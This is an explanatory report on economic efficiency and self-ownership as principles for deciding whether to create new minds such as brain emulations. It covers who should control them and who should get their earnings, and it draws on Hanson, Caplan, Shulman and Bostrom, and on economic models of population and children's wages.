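# Economic efficiency and self-ownership as principles for creating and owning new minds

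## What do efficiency and self-ownership mean, and what are they asked to decide?

Economic efficiency and self-ownership are two principles for judging whether to create a new mind, who should control it afterwards, and who should get what it earns. Efficiency comes from welfare economics, which compares states of society by adding up gains and losses. Self-ownership comes from political philosophy, where John Locke in the seventeenth century and libertarians since have held that each person has the same rights over their own body, mind and labour that an owner has over a thing. Neither principle was developed with manufactured minds in view, but the economist Robin Hanson applied efficiency to them in a 2010 blog post, *Who Should Exist?*, where he imagined competing factories that could make a wide range of creatures to order. These factories might use advanced genetic engineering or emulation,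 in which a program copies a particular human brain closely enough to think and work as that person would.

Ordinary parents get little practice with such choices. Hanson observed that only one pair of parents can have a given child, and even then only if chance at conception produces that child. A factory that makes minds could choose each mind's design and the debts or rights it starts with.

Suppose a firm with one such factory can make a mind that would be glad to live. Building the mind costs $400,000, and power, hardware and upkeep over its life cost another $600,000. Customers would pay $1,050,000 for its lifetime of work, so it would earn $50,000 more than it costs. But the firm must pay to build the mind before any earnings come in. If the mind owns itself and owes nothing from the start, it can pay its own running costs and keep the remaining $450,000, while the firm loses the $400,000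 it spent. The mind cannot promise beforehand to repay the firm, because it does not exist yet. Suppose also that no donor will step in and the firm will not count on gratitude. Then the firm will build the mind only if it can own the mind or enough of the mind's earnings.

This arrangement combines three decisions, though people tend to approve or condemn it as a whole. The first is whether to make the mind. The other two are who runs its life and who gets the money it earns. Both concern control rights, the separable rights to direct a mind's actions, to take its income, and to punish or end it. These decisions can be made separately. A firm could direct all of the mind's working hours but let it keep all earnings above the firm's costs. Or the mind could choose its own work, home and friends but owe the firm $420,000 from its first moment (a birth debt), in which case the firm clears $20,000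 and the mind keeps $30,000. Instead of a debt, the firm could hold an income share, a fixed fraction of whatever the mind earns, much as an investor holds stock. If a donor provided the $400,000 and asked for nothing back, the mind would exist, run its own life and keep its $450,000. These sums make the simplifying assumption that the mind works equally well under every arrangement. Hanson's *Who Should Exist?* also treats existence, control and wealth as separate outcomes of the market, and treats whether the new creatures are slaves as a question about control alone.

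### Efficiency

Economists use the word "efficient" for two standards. The much more demanding one is based on the Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. *The Economic Analysis of Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines this formally in terms of preferences. One state is better than another if every member of society likes it at least as well and at least one strictly prefers it. A state is Pareto-optimal when no Pareto improvement is possible, but that doesn't necessarily make it a good state. If Adam holds all the bread and wants all of it, nobody can feed Eve without making Adam worse off, so the arrangement is Pareto-optimal.

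Almost every large change hurts someone. When Britain repealed the Corn Laws in 1846, bread became cheaper and landowners lost money. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks had such cases in mind when they each proposed a looser test in 1939. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, gives the test's history. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. Kaldor thought that whether the landowners should receive anything was a political question on which an economist, as an economist, could hardly give an opinion.

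A simple example shows how the standards differ. Suppose Adam has $1 and Eve has $2, and a change would leave Adam with $3 and Eve with $1. Together they would be a dollar richer, so the change passes the looser test, but it is not a Pareto improvement because Eve would be worse off. If Adam then paid Eve $1.50, he would have $1.50 and she would have $2.50. Each would have fifty cents more than at the start, so the change and the payment together would be a Pareto improvement.

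Cost-benefit analysis applies the looser test, and from here on this report calls a change "efficient" if its gains, measured in money, exceed its losses. Hanson's rule for creation relies on the same idea. It says that a mind should exist if it would want to and can cover all its costs. He wrote that to turn such a mind away is to reject "a way to potentially make everyone better off", which leaves open whether everyone would actually be better off.

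In *On Liberty vs. Efficiency*, Hanson argues that people have reason to agree to a test under which they might lose and get nothing, because they should judge it as a policy for many disputes at once. If economists estimate everyone's gains and losses fairly, and add cash transfers where those cost little, a person who loses one dispute will probably gain from others. The more disputes the policy covers, the more likely each person is to gain overall. He conceded that partisan sympathies do affect economists' estimates.

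To apply the test to anything other than cash, someone has to put a price on each gain and loss. *Contingent Valuation*, a paper on the survey method of that name, gives the two standard measures. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to get an improvement. Willingness to accept is the least they would voluntarily take to put up with a loss. British officials use both to appraise roads and railways. In HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's guide to judging public spending, the value of travel time reflects what people would pay for a shorter journey or the compensation they would require for a longer one. Hanson's formula also uses both measures. It defines a deal's value to each person as the negative of the compensation that would leave them indifferent between the deal and the status quo, so gains count at willingness to pay and losses at willingness to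 accept.

The two figures can differ widely for the same thing. Suppose a woman lives beside a freight yard and has $300 to spare. If the railway is entitled to run trains at night, she has to buy quiet and can offer at most $300. If she is entitled to quiet, she might refuse any offer under $5,000. If night running is worth $2,000 to the railway, the test favours whichever side starts with the entitlement. According to *Contingent Valuation*, the right measure depends on who holds the property right. The initial assignment is economists' term for the decision about who holds a right before any trading starts, and the baseline is the situation from which they measure gains and losses. For a created mind, the right to be assigned may be ownership of that mind.

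Willingness to pay depends on ability to pay, so her $300 depends partly on her wealth, and a sum of such figures reflects the existing distribution of wealth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares a poor man, Tom, with a rich man, Bill, and finds no good reason to think that their bids measure their well-being on a common scale.

The Kaldor-Hicks test also has a technical flaw, which Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. It can rank one state above another and also rank the second above the first when the move between them raises the supply of one good and lowers that of another. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law explains that adding up money gains avoids this contradiction if there is only one good or if relative prices stay the same. One extra worker will not shift prices, so the problem does not arise for a single mind. Factories that made minds by the million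 would surely change wages, so adding up the gains would need more care.

Finally, the test has to count effects on people outside the bargain. HM Treasury defines an externality as a good or bad effect of a market transaction on anyone other than the buyer and the seller, and pollution is the usual example. If the machines that run the mind in our example do $60,000 of damage to the neighbours, its $50,000 surplus becomes a $10,000 shortfall, and making it is no longer efficient. When the firm that owns the mind sells the mind's work to a customer, the mind is neither buyer nor seller, so by this definition any misery the work causes it is also an externality.

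### Rights and self-ownership

The calculation for Adam and Eve is the same whether or not Eve had a right to keep the dollar. A right limits what others may do to its holder for their own gain or society's. Robert Nozick opened *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the best-known modern defence of libertarianism, by asserting that individuals have rights and that "there are things no person or group may do to them". If Eve has a right to her money, Adam may not take a dollar just because it will bring him two. He may ask for it, and the exchange can go ahead if she agrees. Paying her afterwards would make up for her loss, but it would not replace her consent, which is what permits him to take the dollar.

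The constraint's reach is clearest when breaking it would bring a large gain. Suppose that gently pushing an innocent person to the ground would save ten lives. Weighing benefits against harms favors the push. Full self-ownership forbids it without that person's consent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* lists among the view's harder implications. Nozick left open whether rights might give way to prevent what he called "catastrophic moral horror", so even a strict theory of rights need not be absolute.

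Self-ownership is a claim about which rights of this kind people have. Brennan and van der Vossen (2017), in *The Myths of the Self-Ownership Thesis*, start from ownership of ordinary things, which they treat as a bundle of separate rights, and then ask what the same bundle looks like when a person holds it over themselves. Their example is a car. Carried over to the mind in the factory, the main items are these:

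| Right | Over a car | Over oneself, for the created mind |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Drive it | Choose its own work and how it spends its time |
| Exclusion | Stop others taking or damaging it | Refuse to let anyone confine it, alter it or switch it off |
| Income | Rent it out and keep the fee | Keep what its work earns |
| Transfer | Sell, lend or give it away | Hire itself out or, on some views, sell itself outright |
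| Immunity | Not lose it to unjust seizure | Not lose any of these rights without agreeing to it |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds to these rights a right to compensation after a violation and a right to use force against people about to commit one. Full self-ownership is the strongest set of such rights a person could have. Libertarians disagree about whether people can transfer these rights. Hillel Steiner and Peter Vallentyne allow that a self-owner could sell themselves into slavery, but Murray Rothbard held that nobody can hand over control of their will.

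According to the abstract of *Self-ownership*, the rights of self-ownership include a kind of tax immunity. Owners, unlike renters, owe no payment for possessing and exercising their rights. A mind that begins life $420,000 in debt for its own construction looks more like a renter of itself than an owner, even if it picks its own job. The abstract also says that these are moral rights, which a person can have whether or not any law recognises them.

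Because the rights are separable, saying that the firm "owns" the mind doesn't specify which rights the firm has. Brennan and van der Vossen point out that a landowner may be free to plant crops but not to build, that shareholders own part of a firm, and that someone who really owns a cat may not torture it. Someone could likewise hold legal title to a mind without having any right to hurt it or end it. Theorists disagree about how many rights a bundle can lose and still count as ownership, but many treat the right to exclude others as its core.

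The bundle of rights settles two of the three decisions. The rights to use and exclude determine who controls the mind, and the right to income determines who gets the money. The bundle doesn't settle whether the mind is created, because it includes no right to be made. In the firm's case, self-ownership therefore allows the factory to build the mind but forbids the terms on which the factory is willing to build it, so the mind goes unbuilt for financial reasons. Efficiency instead starts with whether the mind's existence brings a net gain, and gives control and income to whoever makes that gain largest.

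People who dislike the idea of owning persons, even of persons owning themselves, can defend much the same protections on other grounds. Nozick used the term "self-ownership" only once in his book, and Brennan and van der Vossen argue that for him, as for most libertarians, it is a conclusion, not a premise. A Kantian may start from the demand to treat people as ends in themselves. Loren Lomasky derives rights from the fact that people pursue projects of their own, and followers of John Stuart Mill may argue from good consequences. All these arguments lead to strong rights to direct one's own life and to refuse to be used by others. But people who accept those rights can still disagree about money. A left-liberal, for example, may give people full control of their bodies and still let the state tax their wages. The objection to owning a new mind therefore has wider support than the objection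 to taking a share of its income.

A created mind is a being with wants and experiences of its own that someone decided to make. The mind in the firm's case is assumed to be one, and it can also plan, work and understand an agreement about as well as an adult human. These abilities matter because writers on self-ownership usually attribute it to agents, and a creature that could suffer but not plan might need a different kind of protection. An emulation of a human brain, if it worked as described, would be the easiest candidate to accept as a mind. Neither principle can determine whether a particular machine is a mind, because we have to decide whose gains and losses count before weighing costs and benefits, and who has rights before applying a theory of rights.

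## When does efficiency say that a new mind should exist?

Hanson's efficient-creation principle has two conditions: a new mind must want to exist and must pay for itself. In *Who Should Exist?*, a mind pays for itself if the value of its work for others covers the market price of everything it uses over its life, plus payment for any net harm to outsiders. Gifts from those glad that the mind exists count towards its value.

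Taken literally, the first condition would exclude every new mind, because a mind that doesn't exist yet has no wants. Hanson therefore added a line on 1 September explaining that "wants to exist" should mean "would want to exist if it existed". This requires the maker to predict how the mind will feel about its own life. Hanson did not specify when in that life the mind's opinion counts, though a mind that is glad to be alive in its first year could regret it by its tenth.

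A maker who can choose a mind's wants will seldom have trouble meeting the first condition. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that designers could give such minds preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that someone press a certain red button at least once. A factory could presumably build in a strong wish to be alive in the same way. The first condition would still exclude designs for minds that would be miserable and wish they had never existed, but the second would rule out more designs.

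Suppose a mind costs $90,000 to build and run over its whole life. Its hardware does $10,000 of harm to the neighbours, and its work is worth $105,000 to customers. The mind would be glad to exist. Its work is worth $5,000 more than its full cost of $100,000, so creating it is efficient. If it sells its work for $105,000, it can pay its suppliers, give the neighbours their $10,000 and have $5,000 left to keep or share with the factory. No one in this example is worse off than if the factory had not built the mind, and this is the possible gain for everyone that Hanson had in mind. However, the neighbours are fully compensated only if the payment reaches them. If the $10,000 were collected as a tax, they might get nothing. Counting the mind among the winners also assumes that existing can be better for someone than never existing, which philosophers dispute.

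Hanson also thought the rule was little help in deciding which humans people should create today. Supply and demand can set a price when rival sellers offer much the same thing, but only a child's parents can create that child. Someone also has to decide how large an inheritance or debt the child starts life with, and no competition pushes the parents towards a particular amount.

Economists have written more about whether births help or harm outsiders. David Friedman, in *An Externality Exercise*, rejects the argument that each new child takes a share of the world's resources away from everyone else. Where resources have private owners, the child or its parents must offer something of at least equal value to get them. But the child might also pollute the air, commit crimes or vote to take other people's money, or it might cure a disease and help pay off the national debt. When Friedman tried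 to add up these effects, he could not tell whether the total was positive or negative. Bohn and Stuart, in *Calculation of a Population Externality*, considered only greenhouse gases and found that one more birth had a large effect on others under many assumptions. In the example, the $10,000 of harm is probably the hardest of the three figures to estimate, and an error of $6,000 could reverse the rule's result.

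### When factories compete

Hanson's third case is an industry of competing factories. Patents and copyrights do not restrict them much, so if one factory passes up a design that can clearly pay for itself, a rival will make it.

There are far more possible creatures than the available hardware can run, so they have to compete for it. Suppose $40,000 of the $90,000 in the example is rent for the machine the mind runs on. Its other costs and the payment for harm come to $60,000, so it could pay up to $45,000 in rent and still cover its costs. Call this design A. Now suppose there are only three machines, and factories also know how to make four more productive designs.

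| Design | Value of work | Other costs, including harm | Most it can pay in rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $105,000 | $60,000 | $45,000 |
| B | $112,000 | $60,000 | $52,000 |
| C | $118,000 | $60,000 | $58,000 |
| D | $125,000 | $60,000 | $65,000 |
| E | $126,000 | $60,000 | $66,000 |

At a rent of $40,000, all five designs cover their costs, but only three can run, so the factories bid against each other. Design A drops out once the rent passes $45,000, and B once it passes $52,000. If the rent settles at $57,000, C has $1,000 left over, D has $8,000 and E has $9,000.

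D and E won't keep that money for long if factories can copy the best design. A factory that has made one E can make two more and outbid C and D for their machines. Rival factories can do the same, so the rent climbs to about $66,000 and the three copies of E keep almost nothing. This assumes that each copy can sell its work for $126,000. If customers would pay less for the third copy than for the first, another design may still get a machine, but the last mind to get one will barely cover its costs.

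Design A failed even though its work was still worth $105,000 and it did no more harm than before. The rent rose because something more valuable could run on the same machine. So under Hanson's rule, whether a mind should exist depends on which other minds people know how to make. The same pressure applies to minds that are already running. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic competition to push hardware owners to erase "obsolete" minds often and replace them with new ones that produce more.

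High rents will lead firms to build more machines, which will bring rents down until some other input runs short. In NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek describes a similar limit before industrialization, when land was the bottleneck because the population could grow but the supply of land was fixed. In an economy of manufactured minds, the scarce input might be energy, land or some raw material, and its owners would collect much of what the minds produced above their other costs.

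Hanson reached the same result by considering wages in an interview for Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*. He expected the wage for each type of job to fall to the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus a share of the training cost, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. Each copy's share of the training cost would be tiny. If training one emulation as a lawyer cost $1 million and a million copies then practised law, training would add a dollar to the cost of each.

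Competition would also reduce leisure. An emulation that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen needs a machine for the whole day. Hanson pointed out that a copy that works for eight hours and then ends needs only a third as much hardware for the same work. He thought this saving was so large that most working emulations would be short-lived copies. In *The Age of Em*, his book about such a society, the typical emulation is a copy deleted after a short task.

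The economist Bryan Caplan, who has often argued with Hanson about this future, accepted the basic model. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Caplan wrote at Econlib that this had been wrong about biological humans for centuries but would apply once people could copy minds like software.

Subsistence might be much less grim for an emulation than for a peasant. Hanson told Gizmodo that emulations in virtual reality need never feel hunger or physical pain, and that splendid surroundings would cost little compared with running the brain. He also defended low wages by observing that almost all humans lived on them until a few hundred years ago. Caplan, in a review at Econlib (2016), thought that such reassurance backfired. He also expected employers to copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal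 life who would serve without complaint. If he was right, most of the new minds might well want to exist, but partly because employers had chosen to copy people who ask for very little.

Hanson expected a few creatures to do better, getting lucky and growing rich enough to afford leisure and pay for the existence of others, though they would hold only a small fraction of total wealth. The larger exception is inherited wealth. People who owned land or capital before the factories opened could go on living however they liked, and could pay for new creatures of kinds that no factory would make for profit. Caplan summed up the result at Econlib (2011) as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Julian Simon was an economist who argued that growing populations make people richer. Wages for both humans and machines would fall to subsistence, but humans would own the land, the capital and many of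 the robots.

An heir who does no work still satisfies the rule, because they can pay for their existence with their own money. Hanson imagined other creatures complaining that these heirs were exceptions to the rule that everyone must earn their existence, but he still wanted to discourage theft of the heirs' assets. The rule takes the initial assignment of wealth as given, so it can't be used to answer the complaint.

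### Lower wages, gifts and minds that cannot pay

The most familiar objection to the factories is that they would ruin existing workers. The National Academies' *Can a couple's fertility behavior impose costs on society at large?*, a chapter of a 1986 report on population growth, explains why an economist would not simply add the workers' losses to the costs. Pollution does harm that no market price reflects. But when a farmer plants an extra acre of wheat, the price of wheat falls slightly, and consumers gain what other farmers lose. This effect, which works through prices, is called a pecuniary externality. It redistributes income without necessarily making society poorer.

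Suppose ten human clerks earn $120,000 each, and an eleventh customer would pay no more than $105,000 for the same work. The new mind from the first example works for that customer. The other ten customers can now get a clerk for $105,000 too, so they stop paying $120,000 and each human clerk loses $15,000. The clerks' total loss of $150,000 equals their customers' savings, so the net gain is the $5,000 that the mind earns above its costs. Creating the mind is efficient even though the clerks lose thirty times that amount.

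Hanson could fairly answer that every immigrant, school leaver and new machine has such effects. If newcomers had to compensate everyone whose wages they lowered, few would be allowed to work, and it would be odd to charge them for the clerks' losses without crediting them for the customers' savings. The customers could also compensate the clerks. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, found that under plausible conditions a government could tax the gains from such technology without distorting the economy and compensate those who would otherwise lose. But the rule favors making the mind whether or not any government compensates the losers.

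The size of the fall in wages also matters. A clerk can adjust to losing $15,000, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that wages could fall to a level that would keep a machine running but not a human alive. Hanson agreed that most humans would need stocks, land or other assets to survive, and said those without them "may or may not get charity" from other humans. The National Academies add that the loss is no longer just a transfer if people care about poverty or inequality, because more births then harm those people in a way that market prices don't reflect. An economist could put a price on that concern and charge the factories for it, and the price might be high, but the concern of people with no money would add little to it.

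Gifts raise a related problem. Suppose a mind would write music that few people want, earning $60,000 against costs of $100,000. It fails the efficiency test, but it passes if a rich admirer gives $40,000. Another mind that would enjoy life just as much and write equally good music will never exist if it has no admirer. A billionaire can create many minds for amusement, while someone on an ordinary wage who longs to create just one may be unable to afford it.

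Richard Posner, the best-known advocate of judging laws by whether they increase wealth, accepted a similar consequence for human beings. Evans (2006), in *To What Extent Does Wealth Maximization Benefit Farmed Animals?*, quotes Posner's view that people who cannot earn a minimally decent living are "entitled to no say in the allocation of resources" unless someone wealthy cares about them. Evans is more hopeful about the effects of such caring, arguing that farm animals can gain legal protection because humans value sparing them. An unproductive mind would likewise depend on other people's feelings.

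Human children cost their parents a great deal, and most parents never expect the money back, so in Hanson's terms nearly everyone alive began with an existence donation. This makes it hard to object to the gifts themselves. People may still be troubled by how the money that pays for them is distributed, and a rule that starts from market prices cannot correct that distribution.

Even if everyone had the same wealth, Hanson's rule would still exclude minds that could not pay. Suppose a musician would love every day of its life but fall $40,000 short of covering its costs, while a clerk would be only just glad to exist but earn $5,000 more than it costs. Only the clerk would qualify. Under the rule, a mind must be glad to exist, but any happiness beyond that doesn't count unless someone will pay for it. Efficiency is therefore a different standard from total well-being for deciding which minds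 to create. Shulman and Bostrom describe "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that could get far more well-being from the same resources than any human could. Many people who care about creating good lives would want to make such minds first. Hanson's rule would exclude them if they did nothing useful and nobody sponsored them.

The obvious defence of the rule is that somebody has to supply the missing $40,000. The musician would use $100,000 worth of machines, energy and other people's comfort, and would give back only $60,000. If no one volunteers the difference, the state must take it from people who would rather keep it, and the change no longer benefits everyone who already exists. That is a good reason not to force people to pay for the musician, but it doesn't show that the clerk's life is more valuable, so the argument for the rule doesn't support reading "should exist" that way.

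### Is a ban on self-supporting minds aggression?

Hanson expected people to resist the factories, and he compared opponents to tin-pot dictators, who often keep their countries poor because a more efficient economy might not let them take so large a share. He thought people alive today might likewise band together to control all future economies and prevent the creation of self-supporting creatures, to keep their own relative power. Hanson called this "naked selfish aggression" and said he could not support it even if he thought it would work, which he doubted because coordination on that scale is so hard. He offered to help price any large harms to outsiders that opponents could identify, so that creatures who could not cover their full cost would not be made.

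He foresaw the reply that nobody can be unfair to a creature that does not exist. The dictator's actions make real people go hungry, whereas a successful ban on new minds leaves no mind that has lost anything. Shulman and Bostrom trace this argument to the philosopher Jan Narveson, whose slogan was that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On that view, a society that refuses to make the clerk has not attacked anyone, however selfish its reasons.

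Shulman and Bostrom point out that Narveson's position, taken strictly, would leave us with no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and they think most people would reject it for that reason. A more moderate view gives some weight to people who might exist and more to those who already do. Someone who holds this view could count the lost lives against the ban without calling the ban aggression, since failing to give a person a benefit is usually less serious than taking something away.

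A ban does interfere with some existing people, namely the factory owners and their would-be customers, and Hanson's charge would be easier to defend on their behalf. But governments stop willing buyers and sellers from trading for many reasons, some of them unselfish. People might support this ban because they feared for workers without savings or disliked the thought of minds made to work until deletion. Hanson is milder in a passage that appears in *Superintelligence 18*, an online guide to Bostrom's book on machine intelligence. He tells readers who study the details and still want to disown such descendants, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

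Societies could also restrict creation without banning it. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. They expect that societies would soon limit reproduction, perhaps by making would-be parents post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or by issuing a fixed number of permits. A bond fits well with Hanson's second condition because it ensures that somebody has covered the costs before the mind exists. A fixed number of permits could exclude minds that would cover their own costs, and Hanson would presumably ask what harm to outsiders justified the limit.

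## Can a choice be efficient when it decides who exists?

Hanson claims that self-supporting minds could make everyone better off, but the choice to create them changes who "everyone" includes. A Pareto improvement requires comparing each person's position in the two outcomes. *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth* (Golosov, Jones and Tertilt, 2004) illustrates the difficulty with an example. In the first outcome, two people each consume one unit of goods. In the second, only one of them ever lives, and that person consumes two units. The person who lives in both outcomes is better off in the second. The other person has no position in the second outcome, so the comparison can't be made for them.

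Some economists avoided the problem by looking for the population with the highest total or average well-being. Either standard usually identifies one best outcome, whereas many outcomes can be Pareto-optimal. Others held the number of people fixed and compared ways of dividing goods among them, but this comparison can't show whether there are too few people or too many.

### Two ways to compare populations

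The same three economists kept the Pareto test but changed whose gains and losses count. They proposed two versions, A-efficiency and P-efficiency (Golosov, Jones and Tertilt 2007, *Econometrica*). Both start from a list, P, of everyone who could exist. An outcome z specifies which of these people live and what each gets. I(z) is the set of people who live in z, and uᵢ(z) is person i's utility in z.

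An outcome z is A-efficient if there is no other feasible outcome ẑ such that

- uᵢ(ẑ) ≥ uᵢ(z) for every person i who is in both I(z) and I(ẑ), and
- uᵢ(ẑ) > uᵢ(z) for at least one of those people.

The A stands for "alive". P-efficiency applies the same two conditions to every person in P, including those who never live, so unlike A-efficiency, it requires a utility level for never existing.

The two definitions give different results in a simple case with only two feasible outcomes. Either Ann lives alone and eats a whole loaf of bread, or Ann and Ben both live and eat half each. Utility equals the number of loaves eaten, and never living counts as zero.

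| Outcome | Ann | Ben | A-efficient? | P-efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann alone | 1 | 0 (never lives) | Yes | Yes |
| Ann and Ben | ½ | ½ | No | Yes |

The outcome with Ann alone is efficient by both definitions, because sharing with Ben would leave her with half a loaf less. The outcome with both people is not A-efficient, because Ann would do better alone and A-efficiency does not count Ben, who would not exist in that case. It is P-efficient, because P-efficiency does count Ben, who would have nothing instead of half a loaf. The alternative is a history in which Ben never exists, not one in which he is killed.

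By the standard of P-efficiency, there can never be too many births, provided that everyone who lives is better off than if they had never lived and that people who never live are unaffected by how others fare. Under these assumptions, Golosov and colleagues prove that an outcome cannot be a P-improvement on another if it leaves out someone who lives in the other. The person left out would be worse off, and a P-improvement cannot make anyone worse off. In one of their examples, a parent has two children who both work, but one child consumes everything they produce and the other gets nothing. No sensible parent would arrange this, but it is P-efficient, because any alternative would take something from the favoured child.

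A different weakness of A-efficiency is that the people who count change with each comparison. Suppose a parent can have any two of three children, Ann, Ben and Cal, and doesn't mind which. Ben would be happier with Cal than with Ann, Cal happier with Ann than with Ben, and Ann happier with Ben than with Cal. Replacing Ann and Ben with Ben and Cal is an improvement, since Ben is the only child in both pairs and he gains. By the same reasoning, Cal and Ann improve on Ben and Cal, and Ann and Ben improve on Cal and Ann. Each pair can be improved on, so none is A-efficient. Such cycles appear to be rare. Golosov, Jones and Tertilt (2007), in *Supplement to "Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth"*, proved that A-efficient outcomes exist except in special cases.

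The three economists took no position on what utility to give people who never live. Caplan thinks this is one of the easiest things to infer. To the objection that nobody can observe such people, he replies in Bet On It's *Free Disposal* that there are many easy ways to stop existing and almost everyone declines to use them. But someone already alive has friends, plans and a fear of death, which they would not have had if they had never existed. John Thacker, a reader commenting at Econlib (2010), suggested that being born could leave a person worse off and that dying could add a second loss instead of cancelling the first. Caplan's inference would be weaker still for a manufactured mind that could not switch itself off.

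Hanson's efficient-creation principle has something in common with both definitions, but it works like P-efficiency when the question is whether to add a mind. Suppose a mind would be glad to exist and its work would exactly cover its costs. Making it is a P-improvement because the mind gains, but not an A-improvement, because nobody else does. Hanson's rule favours making it. Now suppose a mind would be wretched but very profitable. Making it is an A-improvement, since the factory gains and the mind doesn't count, but P-efficiency and Hanson's rule both count the mind's misery against making it.

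The resemblance doesn't hold for minds that can't pay, such as the musician who would love every day of its life but fall $40,000 short. A world without the musician is not a P-improvement on a world with it, because the musician would lose its life. Hanson nevertheless wanted to discourage the creation of such minds. A-efficiency is closer to his view here, because everyone who lives in both worlds is better off without the musician. His rule is also looser than either definition because it doesn't require anyone to compensate the losers, whereas a change is not an A-improvement or a P-improvement if it leaves even one of those who count worse off.

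### Would efficiency require pregnancies?

Hanson wrote that economic welfare means satisfying people's preferences, whether or not they experience the result, so doing what a dead person would have wanted counts as a benefit. The economist Adam Ozimek replied that counting the preferences of people who don't exist would have absurd results, because society's first priority would then be to bring as many of them as possible into existence, and "the easiest way to do this is to mandate pregnancy."

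Hanson quoted this in *Efficient Isn't Moral*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, and replied that treating efficiency as morality is a serious mistake. He described efficiency analysis as a tool for finding win-win deals, which tend to get people more of what they want, and said it was poorly suited to choosing moral acts.

He still defended counting wants that nobody will experience. Parents want their children to prosper after the parents die, and people who donate to Africa want to help real Africans, not just to feel that they have. A search for deals should therefore include as many things as possible that can have wants and take part in deals. His list included racists, slave owners, robots, animals and "future folk who may or may not end up existing". He added that if enough people found the racists' wants offensive, that offence would count too, and the racists would get little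 of what they wanted. One reader objected that the dead have no wants and can't take part in deals, which is also true of people who don't exist yet.

Hanson did not say directly whether efficiency would favour compulsory pregnancy. Forcing a woman to carry a child is neither a win-win deal nor a P-improvement, because it leaves her worse off. Ozimek's conclusion would follow from a different standard, one that required society to maximise the total value of all possible lives.

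The cost-benefit test protects a woman less. Suppose she would agree to a pregnancy for $200,000, and the child's work would be worth $300,000 more than all its other costs. The gains exceed the losses, so the birth is efficient even if the government compels her and pays her nothing. If she would refuse anything under $2 million, compelling her would fail the test. Hanson would presumably say that in the first case somebody should offer her the $200,000. But much of the gain goes to the child, who can't offer her anything until long after she has to decide.

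Ozimek made much the same point in August 2010, in an argument Caplan discussed at Econlib. He described a "huge market failure" in which the unborn can't contract to pay their potential parents for creating them. If their interests count, he argued, governments should tax everyone alive to subsidise births, ahead of every other charitable cause. He thought this absurd and offered it as an objection to Caplan's view that it is almost always good to create life. Caplan replied that it was a problem only for strict utilitarians and people who want to maximise wealth, and that anyone else could say actual people count for much more than possible ones. In the comments, Ozimek asked why the unborn should count for less, and how much less.

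Earlier that year, two economists had published a formal model of the same market failure. In it, the case for subsidising births does not depend on giving any weight to the unborn.

### Who owns a child's wages?

Golosov and colleagues found that a market economy will produce an efficient number of births if side effects stay within families and each family decides efficiently. Families do so if their members care enough about one another, or if contracts between parents and children are complete enough to let parents effectively dictate what their children do. In *Who Owns Children and Does it Matter?*, Schoonbroodt and Tertilt (2010) ask what happens when parents' affection is limited and the law prevents them from claiming their children's earnings.

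The law has not always prevented this. The Poor Law of 1601 obliged adult children to support their parents in England and in America, and the Napoleonic Code imposed the same duty in France when parents were in need. Before child labour laws, parents typically had access to whatever their young children earned. American parents could also indenture their children, binding them to work for someone else for a term of years. An earlier draft of *Who owns Children and does it Matter?* (Schoonbroodt and Tertilt, 2009) describes a 1793 Pennsylvania Supreme Court decision that limited this power by letting parents bind out a child to learn a trade but not as a servant. In the seventeenth century, several colonies also passed laws under which a court could put a stubborn child to death at the parents' request, although there is no record that any court did so.

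Parents lost most of these rights between the mid-nineteenth and mid-twentieth centuries. England and the United States repealed or stopped enforcing the duty to support elderly parents. By 1938 every American state had laws that effectively banned child labour and made children go to school, and in the 1970s the age of majority fell from 21 to 18. Families also moved apart, which made it harder for parents to collect a share of their children's wages. Almost 70% of Americans aged 65 or older lived with their adult children in the mid-nineteenth century, compared with fewer than 15% at the end of the twentieth. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt call the overall change a shift to self-ownership. They mean mainly that children now own their labour and what it earns, and they leave aside the philosophical question of whether making a child could give parents a right to it.

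Schoonbroodt and Tertilt give their fullest account of the effect on births in *Property rights and efficiency in OLG models with endogenous fertility* (2013). In their simplest case, parents get no pleasure from children and don't care what happens to them. To illustrate with numbers, suppose each parent has 12 sacks of grain in middle age and no income in old age. A child costs 2 sacks to raise. Parents can save grain as capital for the next harvest, but that harvest also needs workers, who can only come from the next generation.

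If children keep everything they earn, nobody has children, because a child costs 2 sacks and brings its parent nothing. There are millions of potential parents, so one extra child would make no noticeable difference to the harvest. When they grow old, there is nobody to work, so their savings produce nothing and they starve.

Suppose that each parent may take half of a child's wage. The parent eats 6 sacks, saves 4 and spends 2 on raising one child. The child's work and the saved grain together produce 10 sacks. Half goes to the parent, who owns the capital, and half to the child as a wage. The parent then takes 2.5 sacks of that wage and the child keeps the other 2.5. Each sack spent on savings or on the child returns 1.25 sacks, so the parent has no reason to shift from one to the other. Parents have 7.5 sacks in old age instead of none. If the child would rather live on 2.5 sacks than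 never live, the child gains too.

Parent and child can't agree to this in advance, for the same reason that the firm couldn't recover its $400,000 from a self-owning mind. Once the child exists, it has no reason to sign. Coase's theorem holds that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient result whoever holds the rights at the start. Here it matters who starts with the rights, because one party doesn't exist yet when the bargaining has to take place.

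### When parents care about their children

Most parents are fond of their children, and the full model allows for this. It is an overlapping-generations model, in which parents are still alive when their children start earning. People live through childhood, middle age and old age. A middle-aged person's utility is

U = u(c₁) + βu(c₂) + Ψ(n, V),

where c₁ and c₂ are consumption in middle age and old age, and β is the weight given to old age. Ψ rises both with the number of children, n, and with their average utility, V, so parents enjoy having children and also want them to do well.

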